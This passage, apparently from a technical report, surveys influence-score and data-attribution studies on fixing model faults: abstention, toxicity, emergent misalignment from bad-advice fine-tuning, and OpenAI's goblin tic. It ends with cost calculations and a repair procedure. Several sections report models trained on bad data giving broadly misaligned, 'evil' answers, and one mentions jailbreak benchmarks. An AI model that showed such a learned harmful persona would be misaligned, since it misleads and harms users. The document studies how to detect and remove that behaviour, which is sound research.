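| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting flagged examples raised abstention by 2 to 16 percentage points more than rewriting random ones, so the scores helped identify which examples to rewrite. But an influence score is meant to predict the effect of removing an example, and the scores did that badly here. The real effects of deletion may have been too small to distinguish from the fluctuations between checkpoints, which Luo and colleagues smoothed before plotting. Even so, a developer could not have used the scores to decide what to delete.

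Another result favours treating the scores as a pointer to relevant examples. On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues selected the examples with the largest scores regardless of sign, and rewriting those worked about as well as rewriting examples selected by signed score. The size of a score helped to find examples relevant to abstention, even without its sign.

The influence formula did better when the researchers applied it to the change they had made. They kept the model and curvature fixed and replaced the gradient of each original answer with the gradient of its refusal. The predicted effect moved towards abstention, most of all for the examples that had originally discouraged it. Rewriting those examples also had the larger final effect in three of the four models. This supports scoring the effect of correcting a transcript rather than removing it. However, Luo and colleagues did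 not use these new scores to choose examples, so nobody yet knows how much the scores would help.

Influence scores also did better than several other ways of choosing examples to rewrite, including TRAK, gradient similarity and the loss. The method that came closest was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, trained here to detect unanswerable questions. Rewriting the examples it selected worked well for discouraging abstention but did little to encourage it, probably because many of those examples already contained refusals. Luo and colleagues did not try asking a language model to find unanswerable questions that had received confident answers. Such a search might do as well as influence scores, since the target is so easy to describe.

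The rewriting had some side effects. The share of abstentions that were justified fell by 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the examples. On the smallest model, accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell by about 2.5 points, but rewriting random examples caused a similar drop.

The side effects were worse when the researchers tried to make OLMo2-7B refuse harmful requests. Rewriting the examples that already encouraged refusal raised its score from 0.79 to 0.88 on one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.80. But the targeted rewriting did much more harm on a test of whether the model refuses harmless requests, where the score fell from 0.52 to 0.25, compared with 0.50 after random rewriting.

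### Removing documents or suppressing tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning toxic language during pretraining. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on 1 billion tokens of web text and ranked the documents by their average influence on a large set of toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the documents and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21%. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage also fell by 13%.

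Scoring whole documents has an obvious weakness here. A document of 2,000 tokens might contain one insult, and its score also includes the influence of every comma and "the". *IF-GUIDE* therefore scores tokens:

1. Average the gradients of many toxic completions and subtract the average for harmless ones.
2. Use this difference to score each training token separately.
3. Pick out the 1% of tokens that do most to encourage toxicity. Start with documents that contain many of them, add one neighbouring token on each side, and stop on reaching 2% of the corpus.
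4. Train the model to make these tokens less likely in their context, while it learns to predict the rest as usual.

If $T$ is the set of selected tokens, the training loss for a document is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j)$$

where $p(x_j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ after reading the text before it. With $\lambda=0$, training ignores the selected tokens, and with $\lambda=1$, it penalises the model for predicting them.

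Coalson and colleagues trained four models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using $\lambda=1$. They generated 25 completions for each test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of these highest scores fell by a factor of 4 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell by a factor of 7 to 10. Using a list of banned words or a toxicity classifier to filter out documents was much less effective.

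These comparisons change two things at once, because the filters remove documents while *IF-GUIDE* penalises tokens. A test on Pythia-410M helps to separate them:

| Treatment of the training data | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 20.8 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 0.44 | 20.6 |
| Remove documents that a classifier rates as toxic | 0.36 | 20.6 |
| Ignore the selected tokens | 0.30 | 20.8 |
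| Penalise the selected tokens | 0.14 | 21.9 |

Ignoring the selected tokens worked slightly better than the classifier filter and accounted for more than half of the total improvement, so the token scores were useful even without a penalty. *IF-GUIDE* does not include a comparison with a penalty on tokens chosen by a word list or a classifier. The document filter used the same classifier that measured the final results, which should have helped the filter and so counts in *IF-GUIDE*'s favour.

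That classifier also chose the toxic completions for the query, so it may exaggerate how well *IF-GUIDE* works. When the researchers assessed the same Pythia-1B outputs with a different classifier, trained to detect subtler toxicity, the measured reduction was by a factor of 2.2 instead of 5. Some gap is expected because the two classifiers detect different kinds of toxicity, but the smaller figure is still a reason to be cautious about the larger one.

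The loss of fluency also grew with model size. Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M, 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. The 29% rise is larger than the 21% rise from removing half the documents, though the latter was measured on a smaller model. Coalson and colleagues attribute the loss to limited training data and expect less damage in larger runs, which they lacked the resources to test. The method also needs careful tuning. Adding no neighbouring tokens, or two on each side, left toxicity on Pythia-410M at 0.44 or more, no better than the banned-word filter.

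In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat *IF-GUIDE* as a good example of learning from a failed intervention. But they argue that it has not shown whether influence scores beat low-compute token classifiers once the compute for finding the tokens is counted, or whether the pattern it found would carry over to another corpus. Scoring 1 billion tokens took 145 hours on one high-end processor with Llama-3.2-1B, and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some shortcuts. Tokens chosen with the small model worked about as well for the larger ones, so a developer could use the faster option.

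### Unwanted traits learned from bad examples

Fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make a language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Attribution is a natural way to investigate it, because the training examples may look nothing like the answers a developer wants to explain.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual query with a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". If $v$ is that direction and $a(x,\theta)$ is the internal state on a test input $x$, the measure of behaviour is $f(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x,\theta)$. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The aim is to find examples that strengthen the trait, rather than examples that share incidental wording with one bad answer.

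Researchers tested influence scores on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using four datasets in which half the examples were benign and half were bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in arithmetic. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait, while training only on those examples strengthened it. Concept Influence separated the good and bad examples better than ordinary influence functions.

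Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster approximations that use no gradients. One runs the original model on a training prompt and measures how much further the training answer lies in the trait's direction than the model's own answer. The other, called Vector Filter, measures only how far the training answer lies in that direction. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the first approximation took 142 and Vector Filter took 57. The approximations worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were less reliable for arithmetic mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely.

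In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The method that needed the least compute did best, although there was little harmful behaviour to remove. Less training may leave a model less harmful whatever the data, so a company that tries this should also train a model on a random 5% for comparison.

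Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used stronger controls and a harder test. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, and all 5,900 examples in each training set were bad advice, so the scores had to distinguish between bad examples. Each experiment used 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order. After training on bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. These were the approximate rates after removing 20% of the examples:

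| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 45% |
| Highest influence on misalignment | 40% |
| Lowest influence on misalignment | 55% |
| Rated most harmful by WildGuard | 45% |
| Rated least harmful by WildGuard | 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers, identified all the advice as harmful but could not identify which examples would do the most damage. Influence scores predicted the damage, and not only at the extremes. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the tenth with the highest scores produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the tenth with the lowest scores produced a rate about 20 points below it.

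Removing the top 20% did little to fix the model, though, which still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A developer who knew that the whole dataset was bad advice would discard it. More often, developers need to find bad examples among good ones. When the researchers mixed the career advice with an equal amount of good advice, the WildGuard classifier told the two apart almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with influence scores.

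The researchers could not explain why some examples were so influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting data by such properties had less effect than selecting it by influence. They also found that scores from other models generally worked less well for OLMo. By contrast, Luo and colleagues beat random selection on their other three models using rankings from their 1-billion-parameter model. Scores from a smaller model may be good enough to find relevant examples but too rough to show which of several bad examples matter most.

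Paulo and colleagues also cite *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), in which Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found that filtering "production" datasets reduced misalignment after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. This is encouraging for developers because most of the other successes involve datasets that researchers had deliberately filled with bad examples.

### The interventions side by side

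The table lists the main retraining experiments. Where a study has no entry for side effects, it concentrated on the target behaviour.

| Study | Models and target | Change to the data | Comparison | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 and Mistral, 7B; emotions and grammar | Train only on flagged examples | Examples chosen by internal similarity | Worse than the comparison | – |
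| Fein and Aranguiz-Dias | Llama 3.2, 1B; human preferences | Remove 10% of pairs | Random pairs; gradient similarity | Accuracy up 1.5%, not significant | – |
| Luo and colleagues | Four models, 1B to 7B; abstention | Delete or double 2.5% of examples | Random examples | Weak and inconsistent | – |
| Luo and colleagues | The same four models; abstention | Rewrite 2.5% as refusals | Random examples, also rewritten | 2 to 16 points more abstention than the comparison | Justified share of abstentions down 1 to 11 points |
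| Luo and colleagues | OLMo2-7B; refusing harmful requests | Rewrite 2.5% as refusals | Random examples, also rewritten | Jailbreak score 0.88, against 0.80 | Score on harmless requests halved |
| Coalson and colleagues | Pythia-160M; toxicity | Remove up to 10% of documents | Original data | Toxicity down by at most 10% | – |
| Coalson and colleagues | Pythia-160M; toxicity | Remove 50% of documents | Original data | Toxicity down 33% | Perplexity 21% worse |
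| Coalson and colleagues | Four models, 160M to 1B; toxicity | Penalise 2% of tokens | Word list and classifier, used to remove documents | Toxicity 4 to 10 times lower | Perplexity 4% to 29% worse |
| Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B; "evil" and sycophancy | Remove various shares of half-bad datasets | Lowest-scoring examples; probe-based methods | Substantially less of the trait | – |
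| Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2-7B; "evil" | Keep the safest 5% of conversations | All conversations; influence functions | Score of 0.8, against 2.3 with all the data | Instruction score unchanged |
| Paulo and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B; broad misalignment | Remove 20% of bad advice | Random examples; WildGuard | 40% misaligned, against 45% | – |

### What separates the successes from the failures

The evidence is clearest on how the kind of change affects the result, because Luo and colleagues made different changes to the same examples. In the earlier example with 900 old transcripts and 100 correct ones, deleting 25 old transcripts lowers the probability of "60 days" only from 90% to 89.7%, so a deletion this small could not work even with a perfect ranking. Rewriting the same 25 lowers the probability to 87.5%, a fall about ten times as large, because each rewritten transcript also adds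 to the small number of correct ones.

Penalising tokens is an even stronger intervention than leaving them out, because it trains the model to avoid them. It is also riskier. When Coalson and colleagues raised $\lambda$ above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

Whether deletion works also depends on how concentrated the cause is in the data. In the bad-advice experiments, training on a random 5% of the examples made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of them, so a developer could delete 95% of the dataset at random and see no improvement. The toxic language in *IF-GUIDE* was spread across many documents but made up a small part of each, so the researchers could target much less text by selecting individual tokens. Even a concentrated cause is hard to remove if the scores fail to identify it, as happened with the 20 harmful examples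 in Li and colleagues' test.

The stage of training affects both how repeatable influence scores are and how much acting on them harms the model. When Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with different seeds, the influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, compared with almost zero for Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models, which were trained from scratch. A shared pretrained starting point probably makes the lists of flagged data more repeatable. *IF-GUIDE* also harmed the model less when applied after pretraining. Up to 800 million tokens of further training reduced average toxicity by a factor of 3 to 5 and raised perplexity by no more than 0.5%.

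But fine-tuning data may only bring out something the model learned earlier. One explanation for emergent misalignment is that training on bad advice activates a harmful persona, a pattern of behaviour the model learned in pretraining. If so, a few remaining examples of bad advice could be enough to trigger it, and ranking the fine-tuning data would not reveal where the persona came from.

The definition of the target is the hardest factor to isolate, because the studies also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues traced each harmful answer separately and did not subtract the influence on a harmless answer. In *IF-GUIDE*, the document scores that failed averaged many toxic completions without contrasting them with harmless ones, while the more successful token scores included that contrast. Paulo and colleagues also included a contrast, giving aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs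 in their query. Luo and colleagues averaged 300 abstentions without contrasting them with attempts to answer. Some of their flagged examples may therefore have affected the probability of short, cautious sentences in general, which could be one reason deleting those examples had so little effect on abstention.

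## Choosing between a data-level fix and a heuristic patch

OpenAI used both a data-level fix and a heuristic patch when its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers about unrelated subjects. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company found the cause, why it changed the training data, and why one model still needed a patch.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

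The habit first attracted attention in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI was already checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had met a few goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming. A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI investigated again, using four searches and comparisons:

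1. Staff compared how often the word appeared under each of ChatGPT's selectable personalities. The "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language, gave 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".
2. They took answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to rate the creature answers higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets.
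3. They tracked both words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt.
4. They searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for the two words and found many examples. Further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well.

OpenAI concluded that the reward had taught the model to use creature metaphors, and that the habit then spread. Some of the model's answers went into later fine-tuning data, which made the next model more likely to write about goblins and so produce more such data.

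OpenAI does not mention influence scores. Simpler searches suited this fault because "goblin" is easy to count and the mentions were concentrated in Nerdy responses, which averaged about 78 times as many as other responses, based on the published shares. Comparing rewards was more informative than counting mentions because it held the task constant, which ruled out the possibility that some tasks simply called for goblins. The reward favoured the creatures in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but that share requires at least 21. A neutral reward would favour the creatures in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 1% of the time.

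This evidence is persuasive but circumstantial, since OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. Influence scores would not have answered that question. They might well have ranked the goblin examples in the fine-tuning data highly, but a word search found those anyway, and an earlier model had probably written many of them. If OpenAI had deleted the examples and kept the reward, the next round of reinforcement learning could have produced more.

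Other faults can't be detected by counting a particular word. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that translates a model's internal states into written descriptions. In five transcripts, the descriptions kept referring to the language of the answer long before the model used it, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

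Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some fine-tuning examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples. They warn that the descriptions they use to form hypotheses often contain false details, so they check the hypotheses against other evidence. Once they had this hypothesis, a language-detection program could have found the faulty pairs. The difficult part was thinking of the hypothesis, and influence scores might also help with that.

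### Why one model needed a patch as well

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

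The data-level fix was for later models. GPT-5.5 received a patch instead because, by then, correcting its data would have meant training it again. More evidence about the cause would not have changed this. The company with the outdated returns policy could face the same problem if it discovers the old transcripts after starting its next fine-tuning run. It might stop a run that takes a day, but it would probably let a two-month run finish and add an instruction about the 30-day limit.

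The patch was easy to remove (OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it), but it applied only to Codex. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user whose model kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins" after an update, though one anecdote isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

There is less evidence on how well the data-level fix worked. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4, but OpenAI attributes this to the end of the Nerdy personality and gives no figures for a model trained after the fix. The filtering also took some judgement, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate and a filter that removed every animal would have deleted useful text.

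A developer can also keep the data unchanged and change what the model learns from it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) plants several habits in preference data, including using "goblin" as a metaphor three to six times in each answer. It then adjusts the reward to counteract the habit while the model trains on the same pairs. This still takes a training run, so it would not have helped GPT-5.5 either, but it could be useful when the affected examples are too valuable to delete and there are too many to rewrite.

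### Five claims that need different evidence

A developer who says that certain transcripts "caused" a fault could mean several things. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues separate five claims that people make on the basis of attribution, and set out what each one needs:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These data contributed | Scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the data will matter in a later training run |
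| This property explains why | Reading the data and considering rival explanations, such as shared wording | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| The relationship holds in new cases | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| This change helps | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
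| This is how the data shape the model's computation | A separately tested account linking the data, the model's internal states and its behaviour | Which change to the data is best |

A developer doesn't have to establish these claims in order. The returns company could correct all its old transcripts, retrain, and show that the change helps, even if it didn't know which transcripts had contributed to the problem. OpenAI has good evidence for its explanation of the goblins but has published little to show that its data changes help.

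A fix can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Suppose the company deletes every transcript from before the policy change and the fault disappears. The old limit may have caused the fault, but those transcripts may also share a template that made the assistant more likely to state a number of days with too much confidence. The company needs to know the cause when it writes a rule for screening next year's transcripts, because a rule about dates would not catch new transcripts that use the old template.

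A high influence score is also a poor guide to which data the next model should be trained on. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, while data that contributed nothing earlier may become useful later. They therefore want developers to use attribution to find a property that makes data useful or harmful, and then build a simple filter for that property. Developers can use the filter to screen new data without computing more influence scores, and can test it on a corpus that wasn't used to find the property.

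### Whether influence scores are worth their compute

Matlin and colleagues argue that a filter derived from attribution should have to outperform data selection methods that need less compute, with the same total compute budget for each. That budget includes storing gradients, calculating scores and running trials, so a method that uses less compute for selection can use the rest for more training. The comparison also limits the time people spend reading examples.

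Matlin and colleagues propose a test in which researchers look for a useful property in 10 billion tokens of text and apply the resulting filter to a separate pool of 20 billion. The researchers train at least three models with each method. The filter succeeds if it improves the target ability more than the best rival method does, while accuracy on other tasks falls by no more than half a percentage point and perplexity rises by no more than 1%. If it fails for two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale. They have not run the test. By the earlier sample-size formula, three models per method would reliably detect only an improvement of more than twice the standard deviation between runs.

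The closest existing evidence is unfavourable to influence scores. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) trained over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on data chosen in different ways, and counted the compute for choosing the data as well as for training. BM25 uses almost no compute and text embeddings use very little. Calculating an example's gradient takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it once, or roughly as much as training on it. If the scoring model is as large as the model to be trained, scoring every candidate example by its gradient takes about as much compute as training on all of them.

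The gradient-based method did best when only training compute was held equal. When the same compute budget also had to cover selection, methods that used less compute to select data usually did better. Yin and Rush estimate that gradient-based selection becomes worthwhile when the model to be trained is about ten times larger than the model that calculates the scores. However, they were choosing data to teach a skill, where missing a few good examples does little harm. A developer looking for the cause of a fault can ruin the repair by missing a few hundred bad transcripts.

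*When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose selected data produce a better model than random data when each gets 100 units of compute for training. If selection takes another 20 units, but selection and training must share 100, the selected data get only 80 units of training. Random data still get all 100, and can produce the better model if the last 20 units still improve it. For a small dataset, selection may never make up for the compute it uses. In one experiment the paper cites, a selection method made up for its extra compute only when choosing about 326,000 examples or more, and the returns company has 20,000 transcripts in total.

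Some evidence supports using influence scores. MATES, which trains a model during pretraining to predict influence, matched the results of random selection in a 1-billion-parameter model with 43% of the compute, including the compute for selection. The comparison was with random data, so it doesn't show that MATES would beat a classifier that needs little compute.

Reusing gradients also helps. When Yin and Rush spread the compute for the gradients over several target tasks, the gradient-based method matched the best alternatives at ten tasks and beat them at 20. A company that expects to investigate 20 faults in one model could also benefit, as long as it doesn't keep the stored gradients for too long. Luo, Zhang and colleagues describe another experiment, in which gradients from an earlier checkpoint gave nearly the same ranking after 40 more training steps, with a correlation of at least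 0.95. But the top tenth of that ranking missed 10% to 22% of the examples that fresh gradients would have put there.

Instead of estimating the effect of a data change, a developer could make the change and see what happens. Matlin and colleagues accept that direct trials, or selectors that use fewer resources, may be enough. They argue that attribution is worthwhile when helpful and harmful examples cancel out within a broad category, or when competing explanations call for different changes.

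Influence scores are also more useful when there are many groups of transcripts to test. If the returns company suspects only two groups, it can test both with a few short fine-tuning runs. If it suspects 50 and each needs eight runs, testing them all would take 400 runs, and scores that narrowed the list to five would save 360. For a fault that the company can describe in a sentence, testing the groups directly will usually be the better choice.

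### A decision with numbers

Suppose the returns company expects the fault to cost 100 over the remaining life of its assistant, counting refunds, complaints and staff time. A patch costs 5 and prevents half of the damage, for a total of 55. A data-level fix costs 20 and removes the fault with probability $p$, but otherwise changes nothing. For now, suppose also that the company has to choose one remedy and keep it. The expected cost of the data-level fix is

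$$20 + 100(1-p) = 120 - 100p$$

which is less than 55 only if $p$ is above 0.65. If the company thinks the fix has an even chance of working, its expected cost is 70 and the patch is better.

A pilot retraining can change this. Suppose it costs 3, passes 90% of the fixes that would work and passes 10% of those that would not. With $p$ at 0.5, half of all fixes pass, and 90% of those that pass will work. After a pass, the company retrains at an expected cost of 30. After a failure, it uses the patch at a cost of 55. The overall expected cost is

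$$3 + 0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 55 = 45.5$$

which is 9.5 less than the cost of patching straight away.

If the pilot passes half of the bad fixes instead, 70% of all fixes pass but only 64% of those will work, just below the 0.65 threshold. The company should then choose the patch whatever the result, and has wasted the 3 it spent on the pilot. With these costs, a pilot is worth running only if it passes fewer than about 39% of bad fixes. A pilot with no control group, or with one seed in a noisy setting, could easily pass more than that.

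The same reasoning applies to influence scores. Suppose a keyword search leads to a fix with a 70% chance of success and an expected cost of 50. If influence scores cost another 8 and raise the chance of success to 75%, the expected cost rises to 53, so the company should use the keyword search. Each added percentage point lowers the expected cost by 1, so the scores would have to raise the chance of success by more than eight points to justify their cost.

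The threshold of 0.65 depends heavily on the company being stuck with its choice. If it can add the patch as soon as a data-level fix fails, the expected cost of trying the fix first is $20 + 55(1-p)$, which is lower than the cost of patching alone whenever $p$ is above 0.36. If the company is stuck with its choice and retraining would do damage worth 10 in other parts of the assistant, the threshold rises from 0.65 to 0.75. If instead the next assistant would learn the same fault from the same transcripts, patching both costs 110 while one data-level fix can cover both, so the threshold falls from 0.65 to 0.55.

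Delay can outweigh all of this. Suppose the damage of 100 builds up evenly over ten months and the corrected model takes four months to arrive. By then the fault has done 40 of that damage, so the data-level fix costs at least 60 in total, even if it is certain to work, compared with 55 for the patch. But the company can use the patch while it waits, and keep it if the fix fails. Doing both costs $75 - 30p$, which is less than 55 if $p$ is above about 0.67, so the fix can be worth adding to the patch even though it is worse on its own.

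All these costs are invented, and a real company would find $p$ the hardest number to estimate. Its own past repairs are a better guide to $p$ than published successes with planted faults. The company can also calculate the threshold first and then ask whether it has good reason to think $p$ is higher, which is often easier than estimating $p$ exactly.

### From a complaint to a repair

The company can work through the following steps, and should stop once a result makes the remaining steps unnecessary. If the fault is causing serious harm, the company should apply a patch first and investigate afterwards.

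1. **Reproduce the fault.** *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends repeated observations in comparable contexts and a comparison with a matched baseline, because a high count alone does not establish a tic. The returns company could put several hundred differently worded questions to the assistant, with any patch switched off, and to the base model it started from. It should also check the prompt and any web pages that the assistant reads. Stop if the fault does not recur, or if it disappears when the company corrects an outdated page. In either case, there is no reason to change the training data.

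2. **Run a cheap search.** The company can break the fault down by product, language and model version, as OpenAI did with personalities. Then it can search the transcripts with keywords or a language-model judge and read a sample of what the search left out. If the search finds clearly wrong transcripts and the sample contains few others, the company can skip the influence scores and go straight to a pilot. If the breakdown leads to a reward or a prompt, it should stop searching the transcripts and correct that instead.

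3. **Compute influence scores over several runs.** The query should contrast "60 days" with "30 days" and average over many wordings. It is worth running a known-cause test first. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives a simple recipe for the planted examples: have a small model answer 10,000 ordinary prompts with an instruction to mention goblins, keep only the answers that do, and hold back 1,000 prompts for testing. Stop if the scores miss the planted examples, if the flagged transcripts change completely from run to run, or if ranking by gradient size alone gives the same list.

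4. **Inspect the flagged group.** Someone should read a sample of flagged transcripts mixed with random ones, without knowing which are which, and write down what seems wrong with each. This makes it harder to invent an explanation for whatever the scores happened to select. Stop if the flagged transcripts are accurate and have no more in common than the random ones. Data written by another model are an exception, because they can pass on traits that no reader would notice.

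5. **Run a pilot with controls.** The company needs four versions of the data: the original, one with the flagged transcripts corrected, one with the same correction procedure applied to an equal number of random transcripts, and one with it applied to those from the cheap search. With four seeds, this takes 16 short fine-tuning runs, which is enough only for a large effect or closely matched runs. The company should decide in advance what counts as a pass. A longer pilot may not help much, since Luo, Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis in which only part of the error in predicting a full run shrinks as the trial gets longer. Stop if correcting the flagged transcripts does no better than correcting random ones. If the cheap search does equally well, use its list.

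6. **Check for side effects.** Before looking at the results, the company should set limits for everything that has to stay the same, such as calm replies to angry customers and correct answers about warranties. Matlin and colleagues advise that a gain on one measure should not offset an unacceptable loss on another. The tests also need enough cases. If two models each stay calm in 90% of 500 conversations, the true difference could still be almost 4 percentage points. Stop if any measure breaks its limit, or if the test is too small to tell.

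7. **Retrain, patch or do both.** The company can now put its revised estimate of $p$ and the expected delay into the calculation above. Stop at the patch if the corrected model would arrive too late or would probably cost more than it saves. If the company does retrain, it should repeat the questions from the first step with the patch switched off. Otherwise the patch could hide a failed fix. If the new model fails, the company should go back to the old one and keep the patch.

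### How much evidence each action needs

Few faults justify all seven steps. Matlin and colleagues recommend tests in proportion to the cost and uncertainty of a decision, and how easily the developer can reverse it matters as well:

| Action | Reversing it | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the flagged transcripts | Nothing to reverse | Scores from a single run |
| Add a prompt instruction | Delete the line | A fault that recurs, and a quick check of ordinary answers |
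| Correct false statements in the fine-tuning data | Restore the saved originals | A person who confirms that each statement is false |
| Delete or rewrite accurate transcripts, then fine-tune again | Go back to the previous model | A pilot over several seeds that beats random and cheap-search controls, with side effects inside their limits |
| Change the pretraining data | Pretrain again | Pilots at more than one model size, a test on data not used in the search, and a comparison at equal total cost |
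| Let customers download the corrected model | Impossible once they have copies | Full tests of the final model, with every patch switched off |

Correcting false statements needs the least evidence of any change to the data. If a transcript gives the wrong limit, the company can correct it without showing that it influenced the current assistant. The company needs causal evidence only to predict whether the next assistant will improve, which helps it decide whether to retrain now or wait for the next scheduled run. But the only reason to delete an accurate transcript is its supposed effect on the model. If the scores misestimate that effect, the company loses a good example and the fault remains.
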